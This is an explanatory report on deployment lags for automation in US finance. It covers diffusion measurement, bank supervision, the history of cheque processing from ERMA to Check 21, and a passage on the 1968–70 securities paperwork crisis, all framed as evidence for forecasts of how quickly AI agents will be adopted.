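# How long regulated finance takes to deploy automation, and what that implies for forecasts of AI agents

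## What a deployment lag is and how it is measured

A deployment lag is the time between the year a technology first does a task well enough for commercial use and the year it reaches a stated level of use, such as half of all firms or half of all transactions. Banks have experienced this lag with cheque-sorting machines, credit scores and cash machines. They now face it with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and take actions in other software. Economic forecasts for AI depend partly on how long the lag lasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

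The capability date is the year someone first showed that a technology could do the task well enough for commercial use. First use is when a financial firm first runs it on real customers or transactions. Adoption is when a single firm starts using the technology, and diffusion is the spread that follows, across firms and across the work inside each firm. Diffusion often stops before it reaches every firm or transaction, and the level at which it stops is the saturation level. Hall and Khan (2003) argue in their economics survey, *Adoption of New Technology*, that diffusion, more than invention, sets the pace of economic growth, because a technology with few users contributes little.

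### What to count, and from when

Online banking shows how much the measured lag depends on the unit counted. *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption* (Hernández-Murillo, Llobet and Fuentes, 2006) traced the spread of bank websites on which American customers could carry out transactions. The first internet-only bank opened in 1995, and Wells Fargo, an established bank with branches, went online at about the same time. About 1,100 banks and savings institutions had a transactional site in 1999. About 4,000 banks had one at the start of 2003, and about 6,600, or 80% of all banks, had one at the end of 2006. Half of all banks had one by the end of 2003, so the lag from first use to that point was about eight years.

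The lag is shorter when measured by the share of deposits held at adopting banks than by the share of banks that have adopted. The banks still without a website at the start of 2003 were small, with 80% fewer branches on average than the banks that had one, and most of them competed against rivals that were already online and held most local deposits. Measuring customer use gives a different lag again, since a bank can build a website long before its customers want to use it. Hall and Khan cite a survey in which 70% of American households used some form of electronic banking in 1995. Most of them used it for direct deposit, an old service by then, and only a small fraction paid bills electronically.

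The number of banks changes too. Hernández-Murillo and colleagues started with 7,788 commercial banks in early 2003. By the second quarter of 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC 2026) counted 4,238 insured institutions, even with savings institutions included. When a bank without a technology fails or merges into a bank that has it, the share of adopters rises even though no bank has newly adopted it.

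Counting the firms that use a technology also doesn't show how much each firm uses it. If 60% of equally large banks each use a machine on a fifth of their loan files, machines handle only 12% of all files. The share of files can also differ from the share of work hours. Suppose a bank receives 100 files a day, of which 90 take a clerk one minute each and ten take ten minutes each. A machine that clears all the easy files handles 90% of the files but only 47% of the work. Hours are usually the better unit for measuring a technology's economic effect, but they are also the unit with the fewest records.

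The start date matters as much. Slides on technology diffusion from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, put fifty years between the invention of spread-spectrum radio and its first commercial use. Its inventors patented the technique in 1942, the US Navy thought it useless, and mobile phones later relied on it. Measuring from the capability date leaves out that kind of wait, but the capability date is itself open to argument. Hall and Khan, following the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, attribute part of slow diffusion to the poor performance of early versions. Anyone who dates capability from the first impressive demonstration will therefore count years of ordinary engineering as delay by users.

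### The logistic curve

Plotted against time, the share of users of a new technology usually traces an S: slow growth, then fast, then slow again. Zvi Griliches described the pattern in his 1957 study of hybrid corn, and economists have fitted it to many technologies since. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of firms, transactions or hours that the technology has reached in year t. K is the saturation level. The midpoint m is the year in which use reaches half of K and grows fastest. The growth rate b sets how steep the curve is, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

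A common summary of speed is the 10–90 span, the time from 10% to 90% of the saturation level. Setting p(t) to 0.9K and cancelling K gives 1 + exp(−b(t − m)) = 1/0.9, so exp(−b(t − m)) = 1/9 and t = m + ln(9)/b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting p(t) to 0.1K gives t = m − ln(9)/b. The span is therefore 2 ln(9)/b, which equals ln(81)/b, or about 4.39/b.

In an invented example, 80% of banks eventually adopt a technology, with the midpoint of adoption at the start of 2010 and b equal to 0.4 a year. The span is 4.39/0.4, or eleven years, from mid-2004, when 8% of banks have the technology, to mid-2015, when 72% do. If the capability date was 1995 and half of all banks have the technology by spring 2011, the deployment lag to half of banks is about sixteen years. That is five years longer than the span, which leaves out the slow early years before adoption reaches 8%. If the saturation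 level were 45%, the span would still be eleven years, but adoption would never reach half of banks, so the lag would have no end date.

The saturation level is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate early. If b stays at 0.4 but K is halved to 40% and the midpoint moves back to spring 2008, the new curve starts out almost the same as the original. Both are at 1.4% at the start of 2000. At the start of 2003 the original is at 4.6% and the new one at 4.3%, a difference within the margin of error of any survey of banks. The original nevertheless levels off at twice the height of the new one. Data from a technology's first few years can therefore give a fair estimate of its growth rate but almost no information about its saturation level.

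Spans from different studies may not be directly comparable because researchers choose different end points. In *The 'b's' Knees* (2026), Levinson compares the usual conventions and asks researchers to state which one they use. On the invented curve above, the time from 15% to 85% of saturation is under nine years, and the time from 1% to 99% is twenty-three. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) fits a logistic curve to the spread of internet addresses across countries and finds an average 1–99 span of 16.1 years, against earlier estimates of about 100 years for steam power and 60 for electrification. The equivalent 10–90 span for internet addresses is 7.7 years. The saturation level was 0.32 addresses per person, or roughly one for a household of three.

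### The hazard rate

An industry-wide adoption curve doesn't show which firms adopted early or why. Economists study this with the hazard rate, the probability that a firm adopts a technology in a given period if it has not done so before. If T is the period in which a firm adopts, the hazard is h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t). If 1,000 banks lack a technology in January and 50 adopt it by December, the hazard is 5% a year. In the online-banking data, the rate was about 5% a quarter. At a constant 5% a quarter, half of the banks not yet online would have gone online in a little under three and a half years; 59% actually did so in under four.

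Data usually end before the last firm has adopted, so the average lag among firms that did adopt is too short because it leaves out the slowest. A hazard model avoids this by counting each firm in every period until it adopts, so a bank that never adopts still adds its years of waiting to the estimate. The model also allows a firm's size or profits to change from one period to the next. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) was an early application of the method to banks, covering their adoption of cash machines.

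The hazard and the S-curve describe the same process. On a logistic curve, the hazard among firms that will eventually adopt equals b × p/K. It starts near zero and climbs towards b as the technology spreads, as one would expect if firms learn from, or fear, those that have already adopted.

### Why firms adopt at different times

The most consistent finding is that larger banks adopt sooner. Hernández-Murillo and colleagues cite a consulting firm's estimate that setting up a transactional website in-house cost more than $500,000 in 2000, while an online transaction cost about one cent, compared with a dollar at a branch. A bank therefore needed about half a million online transactions to recover the setup cost. A large bank could reach that number quickly, but a small one might never do so. Small banks could, however, buy the service from a supplier for much less. Available money also matters.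 In the same study, a one-point increase in the percentage of bad loans cut a bank's chance of adopting in a given quarter by about half a percentage point, or roughly a tenth of the usual rate.

Rivals' adoption can speed up or delay a bank's own. Each rival that adopts leaves less profit for the next firm to win, but also increases what a bank loses by not offering the service. Hernández-Murillo and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger. Among banks whose adopting rivals held over 80% of competitors' local deposits in 2003, 62% went online by the end of 2006, compared with 44% where those rivals held under 20%. The latter group had only 98 banks, but the effect held up in a model with controls for bank size, market concentration and local incomes. Gourlay and Pentecost's *The determinants of technology diffusion* (2006) found little evidence that rivals' adoption mattered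 for British cash machines from 1972 to 1997, so the effect can't be assumed to hold generally.

Some technologies have a network effect, meaning they are worth more to each user as more people use them. The effect is direct for the telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one. It is indirect for the DVD player, because film companies release more discs when more households own players. Cash machines also have a network effect, since customers value a card more when it works in more places. Where the effect is strong, each firm has a reason to wait for the others, so a whole industry can delay adopting a technology that every firm in it wants.

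Firms also wait because they do not know enough. In epidemic models, news of a technology passes from users to non-users like an infection, and that alone produces an S-curve of adoption even if all firms are alike. Hall and Khan add that well-informed firms also have a reason to delay, because they cannot recover most of the cost of adopting and the benefit is uncertain. Waiting keeps the choice open, so a careful firm adopts only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost by some margin.

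Reorganising a firm around a new machine often costs more than the machine itself. Hall and Khan retell the economic historian Paul David's account of the electric dynamo, in which factories were slow to benefit because owners had to rearrange the whole plant around it. Large firms can find such changes harder because they have more layers of management and more staff trained in the old way. Banks also have many legacy systems, which are old software that still runs essential work and is expensive or risky to replace. A new technology usually has to exchange data with these systems before it is useful.

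Regulation also affects how quickly firms adopt technology, and Hall and Khan found that it can speed adoption or slow it. When American regulators limited price competition between airlines, the airlines competed by buying new aircraft sooner. Strict environmental rules led new American paper mills to adopt cleaner equipment but also drew money away from other investment.

### Permission, rules and examination

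A bank needs a licence, or charter, before it may take deposits. Governments require one because banks lend out money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so a failure can hurt savers, the public fund that insures them, and other banks. In the United States, either the federal government or a state can grant the charter, and the type of charter determines who supervises the bank.

Two firms that use the same software for the same task can have different supervisors. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) describes how supervision is divided. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which have a federal charter. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state banks that have joined its system and the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises the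 other state banks. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025) explains that state banks also answer to their own state's banking agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes consumer rules for all banks and supervises those with more than $10 billion in assets. Outside banking, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees brokers and the agencies that settle share trades, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

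Supervisors oversee banks through rules, guidance and examination. Statutes and regulations are binding rules, while guidance is an agency's published view of good practice. In *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the OCC confirmed that its guidance lacks the force of law and that its examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rewrote their guidance on model risk management, which covers the checks they expect a bank to make on a statistical model before and during use. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. In *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the consultancy Patomak quotes the guidance's warning that supervisors may still act against unsafe practices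 that result from poor management of models.

Examination is the part that outsiders see least. Examiners inspect a bank's books and systems and report what they find. Their main formal criticism is the "matter requiring attention", a problem they expect the bank to fix. The think tank American Action Forum describes these findings as informal in law but often equivalent to orders in practice. An OCC and FDIC rule that took effect in November 2026 limits when examiners can issue them. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may do so only for a breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which the bank may decline to act on. The Federal Reserve did not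 join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Examiners are backed by stronger powers, which the two agencies list in the Federal Register (2026): orders to stop a practice, fines and, as a last resort, the end of a bank's deposit insurance. Opponents of the new rule told the agencies that it would keep examiners from catching risks early, while one supporter complained that a high share of findings had concerned matters other than financial risk. Whichever side is right, a bank may hold back a technology that no rule forbids because it expects an examiner to object. Examination reports are confidential, so such a delay leaves far less evidence than a statute does.

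## Cheque processing, 1950 to 2010

American banks moved cheque sorting and bookkeeping onto machines between the late 1950s and the 1970s. They kept carrying paper cheques around the country until 2010, although one large bank was already working from digital images in the mid-1990s. Ordinary commercial causes explain most of the delay in adopting machines, while a published legal rule played a large part in the delay in giving up paper. The rule's effect is easier to date than that of an examiner's private objection.

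A cheque is a written order from a customer to a bank to pay someone else. The recipient usually deposits it at a different bank, which must then collect the money from the payer's bank. In 1950 clerks did this work by hand and with adding machines. They recorded the amount of each cheque, checked that the cheques in a deposit added up to the total on the deposit slip, and sent cheques on other banks away for payment. Bookkeepers at the payer's bank then subtracted each amount from the payer's account.

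### ERMA, 1950 to 1966

Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1950, and its bookkeepers could not keep up with the work. According to SRI's *Banking automation*, an experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts an hour, or about 2,000 a day, while the bank was gaining 23,000 accounts a month. If each account needed posting every working day, the bank needed about twelve more bookkeepers every month just to handle the new accounts. Branches closed by 2 p.m. so that staff could finish the day's entries.

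The business-machine makers IBM and Burroughs were not interested in designing a solution, as Spicer (2023) recounts in *ERMA Can Do It!* The bank instead hired the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, agreeing in November 1950 to pay $15,000 for a six-month study and a general design. Manufacturers still would not build the machine, so SRI took on a further contract, worth $875,000, for a working prototype called ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting).

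The bank had to change its cheques before any machine could process them. Blank cheques carried no account number, and branches kept their accounts in alphabetical order, so they had to reshuffle the list for each new customer. SRI persuaded the bank to number its accounts and print the number on every cheque.

Reading that number by machine was the hardest part. SRI's engineers first tried photoelectric scanning, which worked in the laboratory. But on used cheques, cancellation stamps and endorsements covered the printed codes, and errors and rejections rose to unacceptable levels, according to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*. Ken Eldredge of SRI solved the problem by printing the characters in ink containing magnetic particles. The reading head sensed only the magnetised ink, so stamps on top of it made no difference. The head could also detect a second cheque stapled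 to the first and reject the pair. The method became known as magnetic ink character recognition (MICR).

SRI demonstrated the ERMA prototype to the press in September 1955. In July 1956 it showed magnetic-ink reading to a committee of the American Bankers Association, the banks' trade body. That autumn the prototype kept a real branch's accounts for three months alongside the bank's own records. According to SRI's history, the trial proved that the machine could do all the accounting, but Spicer writes that the prototype never worked fully reliably. General Electric, which won the manufacturing contract, could reuse little of the prototype and designed a new computer with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The capability date is therefore 1956 by SRI's account and close to 1959 by Spicer's.

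Bank of America received the first production machine in September 1959 and another 32 over the next two years. By 1966 its twelve regional centres served all but 21 of its 900 branches and handled more than 750 million cheques a year. Although the bank had commissioned the technology and needed it badly, it took about seven years from first use to extend the system to almost all its branches.

### How a shared standard spread

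MICR let any bank's machine read any bank's cheque, in the following steps:

1. A printer puts two numbers along the bottom edge of each blank cheque in magnetic ink. One identifies the paying bank and the other the customer's account. The characters have a fixed shape and position, and people can read them too.
2. The customer writes the cheque, and the payee deposits it at another bank. A clerk there reads the handwritten amount and keys it into a machine, which prints the amount beside the other numbers in the same ink.
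3. A sorting machine magnetises the ink, reads the number of the paying bank and drops the cheque into the pocket for that bank.
4. The cheque travels to the paying bank, often through a Federal Reserve Bank, whose sorters read the same number.
5. The paying bank's machine reads the account number and the amount, and its computer subtracts the money.

Bank of America could have printed a private code on its own cheques. But if each bank had used its own code, its sorters could not have read most of the cheques its customers deposited, because other banks had issued them. Even in the late 2000s, after decades of mergers, payees deposited only 26% of American cheques at the bank that had issued them, according to *Getting Rid of Paper* (Humphrey and Hunt, 2012). Because of this network effect, a sorter was worth more to its owner as more of the other banks printed the same characters. After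 the 1956 demonstration, the association's committee recommended magnetic ink, and the association made it the standard for member banks.

The Federal Reserve had its own reason to want the standard, since it collected cheques for other banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1967) reported that its high-speed equipment handled 60,000 fully encoded cheques an hour. Cheques without the right characters went through low-speed equipment at about 1,500 an hour, or were sorted by hand, which was slower still. If 2% of a batch of 60,000 cheques lack the characters, the 58,800 encoded cheques take 59 minutes and the other 1,200 take 48 minutes on the low-speed equipment, which is 45% of the total machine time. If 8% lack the characters, they take 78% of it.

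In August 1966 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Collection of Items Requiring Special Handling as Noncash Items* (1966) gave banks just over a year's notice that, from 1 September 1967, the Federal Reserve would treat a cheque as an ordinary cheque only if it carried the paying bank's number in magnetic ink. Cheques without the number would take longer to process, and the banks that sent them in would wait longer for their money. By April 1967 only 2% of the cheques that reached the Federal Reserve lacked the number, with district figures ranging from 0.55% in Boston to 6.4% in St. Louis. Some banks may have hurried because of the coming rule, but most of the change probably came before it, during a decade in which the trade association, the large clearing banks and the Federal Reserve urged banks to convert.

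Computers spread through banks much more slowly than magnetic-ink characters spread across cheques, because a bank could order cheques with magnetic ink without having a computer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1986), citing the association's surveys, reported that 21% of banks had some computerised operations in 1965 and 97% in 1980. A logistic curve through those two points, with a saturation level of 100%, reaches its midpoint in early 1969 and has a 10–90 span of about fourteen years. These figures are rough, because two points are not enough to test whether the curve is the right shape. On this estimate, the deployment lag to half of banks was about thirteen years from SRI's 1956 trial, or ten from the first production machine.

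Most banks reached that level without buying a computer. Karl Skousen, in a thesis on electronic data processing in banks, identified the cost of equipment as the factor that had limited its adoption. Smaller banks avoided this cost by sharing machines or by renting time from service bureaux and from larger banks that already handled their cheques. In 1965, 6% of banks had a computer on their own premises and 15% used someone else's. By 1980 the shares were 26% and 71%. In that year 75% of banks with assets of $500 million or more had their own computer, compared with 45% of medium-sized banks and 23% of small ones. Renting therefore accounted for much of the spread of computing, and counting only the banks that owned computers would have put adoption in 1980 at only 26%.

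Even with these machines, clerks still had to read the handwritten amount on every cheque and key it in, at a rate of 1,300 to 2,000 cheques an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The fastest sorters of the mid-1970s could process 100,000 an hour, so running one at full speed took the output of 50 to 77 clerks. In 1984, when Americans wrote about 40 billion cheques, the Bureau still described cheque processing as labour-intensive and expected no great improvement in keying equipment for several years. Commercial banks employed 1.52 million people that year, 60% more than in 1970.

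### Why the paper stayed

The number of cheques kept growing for another decade. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Finance Sector*, put the American peak at 49.5 billion in 1995, by which time the Netherlands had largely stopped using them. Much of Europe relied on giro payments, in which payers tell their own bank to send money to the payee's account. The instruction starts at the bank that holds the money, so no slip of paper has to travel back there for collection. National postal services had built the giro networks, first on paper and later electronically. Americans had no comparable network and had used cheques for most non-cash payments since the nineteenth century.

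Slow cheque processing also benefited some payers. If a company pays a $1 million bill by cheque and the cheque takes three days to reach the company's bank, the company can use the $1 million for three more days. The value of cheques in transit is called the float. Humphrey and Hunt describe it as close to a zero-sum game, since whatever the payer gains the payee loses. Both sides still spent money on it. Some companies paid their bills from accounts at distant banks to lengthen the trip, and payees' banks hired aircraft and couriers to shorten it.

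The Uniform Commercial Code, the body of commercial law that the American states share, entitled a paying bank to receive the physical cheque before it paid. The rule dated from a time when banks compared signatures by hand. Banks had long since stopped inspecting most cheques, but many still insisted on the paper because they and their business customers kept the float while the cheques travelled. A paying bank could agree to accept an electronic message instead, but nobody could force it to.

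### The automated clearing house

In the 1970s, banks tried to avoid paper cheques with the automated clearing house (ACH), which exchanges payment instructions between banks as computer files. An employer gives its bank a file that lists each worker's name, bank number, account number and pay. The clearing house passes each entry to the worker's bank, which credits the account. An electricity company can also use the system to collect a monthly bill directly from a customer who has given permission. The Federal Reserve ran the system at the commercial banks' request, and private operators joined later.

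ACH payments grew slowly at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 50 million in 1976, 92% of them from the US Treasury, which used the system for Social Security benefits and federal pay. The total reached 557 million in 1984, still only 1.4% of the number of cheques. By about 2010 it was 19 billion a year. Humphrey and Hunt attribute the slow start mainly to the difficulty of getting each customer's permission. Paying banks also had little to gain, since an electronic payment gave them no float.

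A network effect may also have held the system back, because a bank can send an ACH payment only to a bank that can receive one. In *Network Externalities in the Market for Electronic Check Payments*, Stavins (2003) summarises two tests for this effect that she and Gautam Gowrisankaran had applied to the ACH. The first looked for clusters, because if each bank gains from its neighbours' adoption, some local markets should have much higher adoption rates than others with similar banks and customers. The second looked at market concentration. A bank in a competitive market ignores the benefit that its adoption brings to rivals, so it may hold back even when adoption would benefit the market as a whole. A bank with most of the local business captures more of that benefit and should adopt sooner. The results of both tests were consistent with a network effect. Stavins suggests that this could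 help explain why Europe, with its more concentrated banking markets, moved to electronic payments faster.

Some of the apparent network effect may be a transport effect, because banks in remote places pay more to transport paper and remote markets tend to be concentrated. Clusters can also form because neighbouring customers have similar habits. Stavins ran the same tests on the Federal Reserve's electronic cheque services, using data from 2000 and 2001 on 21,547 banks, credit unions and savings institutions, and did not find reliable evidence of a network effect. She had expected any effect there to be weaker, because banks used those services mainly in their own back offices and didn't need to coordinate with one another.

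One of those services was electronic presentment, in which the Federal Reserve, with the paying bank's consent, sent it the numbers from the bottom of the cheque before the paper arrived, or kept the paper. By 2002 a quarter of the cheques that banks deposited with the Federal Reserve were presented electronically. In Stavins's figures for early 2001, 24% of commercial banks with assets under $100 million used the most popular version, compared with 11% of those with more than $1 billion. This reverses the usual pattern of larger banks adopting first, but the figures leave out cheques that large banks exchanged directly with each other. In a discussion published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2007), Fred Herr recalled the 1980s and 1990s as a time of false starts, when banks heard that paper cheques were going away and then watched the number grow.

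### Cheque images inside one bank

Digital images let banks stop carrying cheques from desk to desk years before they could stop carrying them to each other. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied the change at one of the twenty largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. They conducted 25 interviews over 15 months beginning in April 1998, watched about ten hours of work in each of two departments, and collected the bank's records of pay and productivity.

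Cabot introduced imaging in 1994. A camera photographed both sides of each cheque as it went through the sorter, and staff in both departments could view the images on their screens. Software read the amount, replacing part of the keying that had limited earlier automation. The bank reorganised the remaining work in opposite ways on its two floors. Pay in the table is in 1998 dollars.

| Department | Measure | Before imaging | 1998 |
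|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits (downstairs) | Staff per million cheques | 67 | 53 |
| Deposits (downstairs) | Hourly pay | $10.03 | $9.51 to $11.00, plus bonuses for keyers |
| Exceptions (upstairs) | Staff for 65,000 exceptions a day | 650 | 470 |
| Exceptions (upstairs) | Hourly pay | $10.64 | $13.50 |

Downstairs, one proof machine operator used to remove the staples, turn the cheques the same way, key the amounts, add up the deposit and trace any error. Moving paper between people was expensive, which is probably why one person did everything. Once the bank could send images of cheques between workers at almost no cost, it split the job into three. Preparers removed staples for $9.51 an hour, keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read, and image balancers traced errors on screen for $11.00 an hour. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour with bonuses. By 1999 the software was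 reading 57% of amounts, but staff per million cheques had fallen by only 21%, because people still had to remove staples, read bad handwriting and deal with deposits that did not add up.

Upstairs, clerks dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stopped payments and large cheques whose signatures needed verifying. At first, each clerk handled one type of problem. A single cheque could cause several, and the bank sometimes wrongly charged the customer for both an overdraft and a stopped payment because no one clerk saw the whole case. After asking the clerks what they would change, managers gave each of them a block of customer accounts and trained them for 80 hours to handle every type of problem in those accounts.

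The bank began this reorganisation before the imaging system was ready, and the number of staff needed fell from 650 to 530. Imaging then cut it to 470, so the reorganisation accounted for two-thirds of the saving. The bank could have reorganised years earlier, but managers told Autor and colleagues that they had been too busy absorbing the banks they had bought. The researchers add that the case for reorganising may have become compelling only once managers knew that imaging would increase the gain. The two-thirds figure depends on the order of events, since imaging might have saved more if it had come first. The evidence comes from one bank and uses management's own productivity figures.

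Cabot laid nobody off. Downstairs, the number of cheques grew from one million to 2.8 million a day, so employment rose from 67 to 148 even though each cheque took less labour. In the exceptions department upstairs, 30% of the clerks left each year, and the bank reduced staff by not replacing all of them. In 1998 that department still had about three-quarters of the two departments' combined staff, although it dealt with only a small percentage of the cheques. Even with software that handled every routine cheque perfectly, the bank would still have needed most of the two departments' labour.

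Cabot could not use the images to collect payment from other banks, because Federal Reserve rules required it to send those banks their cheques on paper. State rules also let customers demand their own cancelled cheques, and two-thirds of Cabot's customers did. So Cabot went on sorting, packing and shipping paper that its staff no longer needed to look at.

### Check 21 and the end of the paper, 2001 to 2010

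The attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Aircraft were grounded for several days, so cheques could not cross the country, and the float rose to $47 billion, about eight times its normal level. Federal Reserve officials put together a temporary network of trucks (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2018). Transport was costly even in an ordinary year. *Exchanging images of checks rather than paper will be costly to implement* (Marlin, 2003) put the Federal Reserve's bill for moving cheques at $71.8 million. The Federal Reserve asked Congress to change the law, and the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act (Check 21) passed in October 2003 and took effect a year later.

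The Act created the substitute cheque, a paper print of the front and back of the original with the same legal standing, but did not require any bank to accept an electronic image. A bank in Boston could photograph a cheque drawn on a Los Angeles bank, send the image electronically, and have a printer near the paying bank produce the substitute for delivery. Paying banks could still insist on paper, but they no longer gained days of float by doing so, and handling billions of printouts cost them more than accepting the images. Almost all of them soon agreed to take the images, and by the end of 2010 the number of substitute cheques had fallen to practically zero.

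Humphrey and Hunt found from the Federal Reserve's records that image clearing began in the last quarter of 2004, grew fastest in 2007, accounted for half of the Federal Reserve's cheques late that year, and had replaced practically all original paper by 2010. It reached half about thirteen years after Cabot first used images in 1994, and ten of those years came before the law took effect. The legal right to the paper may not explain all ten, because banks also needed common technical formats. They agreed on these early enough for manufacturers to have equipment ready soon after the Act. Without that preparation, an identical law in 1994 might have worked more slowly. The Federal Reserve also kept its image prices low and gave banks an extra hour to deposit images each day. As paper volumes fell, the unit cost of paper rose and courier services shrank, which pushed the remaining banks to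 switch. Still, voluntary electronic presentment had reached only a quarter of the Federal Reserve's cheques after years of promotion, while image clearing took six years to reach nearly all of them once paying banks no longer had a reason to refuse.

The savings were large, but they came later than the adoption of images. In 2006 the Federal Reserve processed 8.8 billion paper cheques at an average cost of 9.6 cents each. In 2010 it processed 8.4 billion images at 2.5 cents each, a fall of 74%. At the 2010 volume, that difference saved $0.60 billion. Commercial banks do not publish their cheque costs, so Humphrey and Hunt assume the same saving on each of the 7.9 billion images those banks exchanged, which adds $0.56 billion, for a 2010 total of $1.16 billion. They also estimate that faster payment saved businesses $1.37 billion in borrowing costs and consumers perhaps $0.64 billion, though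 they acknowledge that cheque writers lost the matching float.

The saving per cheque is 7.1 cents measured against 2006, but 1.8 cents measured against 1998, when the Federal Reserve processed paper cheques for 4.3 cents each. The 2006 comparison is fairer because the number of cheques was falling anyway, and a paper system with fewer cheques would have been expensive to run.

That rising unit cost also hid the benefits of imaging during the transition. In late 2007, when images made up half of the volume, a paper cheque cost 17.5 cents to process and an image 4.8 cents. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed the two together and found no overall gain in efficiency. The finding was accurate at the time. The Federal Reserve paid for both systems for six years, and their combined average cost did not fall below its 2004 level until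 late 2010.

Customers were slower to give up paper than banks were. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services, customers deposited only 22% of cheques as images in 2015 and 52% in 2021. Cheque use had fallen to 11.2 billion cheques by 2021, less than a quarter of the 1995 peak. In March 2026 two bank trade associations asked the Federal Reserve to plan a long-term end to its cheque services (*ABA, CBA offer plan for Fed to wind down paper check services*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

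## Securities settlement, from the 1968 paperwork crisis to next-day settlement

American share trading, like cheque collection, ran on paper that people carried from one firm to another. A trade settles when the buyer receives the security and the seller receives the money. In the 1960s the security was usually a printed certificate that gave its holder a claim to the shares. In 1968 brokers began to replace deliveries of certificates with book entries, which are changes in a central record of who holds what. But the standard time between a trade and its settlement stayed at five business days until 1995 and did not reach one day until May 2024.

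### Settlement with certificates

When two brokers agreed a trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, each wrote the details on a pad, and their firms sent both versions to a clearing corporation, which compared them. After this process broke down, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees brokers, examined it and reported that the two versions disagreed in 5 to 7% of exchange trades (SEC, 1971). When they disagreed, clerks had to trace the mistake. The clearing corporation also worked out how many shares each firm owed and told it where to send them. A firm that had bought 900 shares of a company and sold 1,000 had to deliver 100.

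A messenger took the certificates to the buying firm. If the new owner wanted a certificate in his own name, the firm sent the old ones to a transfer agent, usually a bank, which kept the company's list of shareholders. The agent cancelled the old certificates and issued new ones. North American Rockwell, a consultant to the American Stock Exchange, found in 1969 that a transfer took six business days and could have taken less than two. The average broker used 33 different documents to complete one customer's trade.

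A firm that did not deliver shares on time had a "fail", and one fail could cause others. If firm A owes shares to firm B, and B has already sold them to firm C, A's fail leaves B with nothing to deliver. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little found that in the summer of 1968 only 65% of trades on the New York Stock Exchange settled on time. For over-the-counter trades, which brokers made directly with each other instead of on an exchange, only 20% settled on time, and the slowest 1% took more than 78 days.

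### The crisis of 1967 to 1970

In 1965 the New York Stock Exchange forecast that trading would reach 9 to 11 million shares a day by 1975, according to the SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971). The daily average in 1964 was 4.89 million, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. In 1968 the exchange's volume was 2.93 billion shares, or about 13 million per trading day. Its member firms had about $850 million in fails, or trades not settled on time, at the end of 1966 and $4.1 billion at the end of 1968.

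The markets responded by trading less, as the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971) recounts. In January 1968 they cut the trading day to four hours for six weeks. In February the standard settlement period rose from four business days to five to give clerks more time. From 12 June the markets closed one day a week until the end of the year, and they kept shorter hours throughout 1969. Time's *Wall Street Blue Days for Brokers* reported that the exchange's member firms had also increased their processing staff by 36% in a year and were spending more than $100 million a year on automated equipment.

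Many brokers collapsed only after the backlog had shrunk. Trading volume and share prices fell in late 1969 and early 1970, just after firms had paid for the staff and machines to handle record volumes. In those two years 129 of the exchange's member organisations closed, merged or sold themselves to other firms. Goodbody and Company, the fifth-largest American brokerage, closed in October 1970, according to the SEC Historical Society. The exchange set aside $75 million to protect customers of the firms it had to liquidate.

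Computers did not save these firms and sometimes made matters worse. The SEC found that firms had moved their records onto new computers without maintaining the old records until the new system was shown to work. When the equipment malfunctioned, a firm could lose track of what it owed and even of the certificates in its own vault. Rockwell found that each firm had written its own programs, often without documentation, so a program could become unusable when its programmer left. A firm with good computers still had to wait for certificates from firms without them. The exchange acknowledged that even its most efficient members suffered from failures at other brokers, banks and transfer agents.

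Historians and the exchange disagree about how much brokers had neglected automation before the crisis. The SEC Historical Society argues that fixed commission rates protected brokers from competition, so they did not computerise as other American companies did. The exchange wrote in its 1971 chronology that many members had installed automated equipment in the late 1950s and early 1960s. But it was defending its own members, and the SEC's study found that the industry had long put its effort into sales and treated the back office as a burden.

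### From certificates to book entries

Much of the waste had procedural causes. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation working for the exchanges, estimated that brokers spent $125 million handling New York Stock Exchange fails at the peak levels of 1968. It thought steps such as accepting partial deliveries and speeding up transfers could cut this to $36 million within a year, and that a depository holding the certificates of brokers, financial institutions and the public would cut it to $17 million. On these estimates, better procedures alone offered more than four-fifths of the possible saving.

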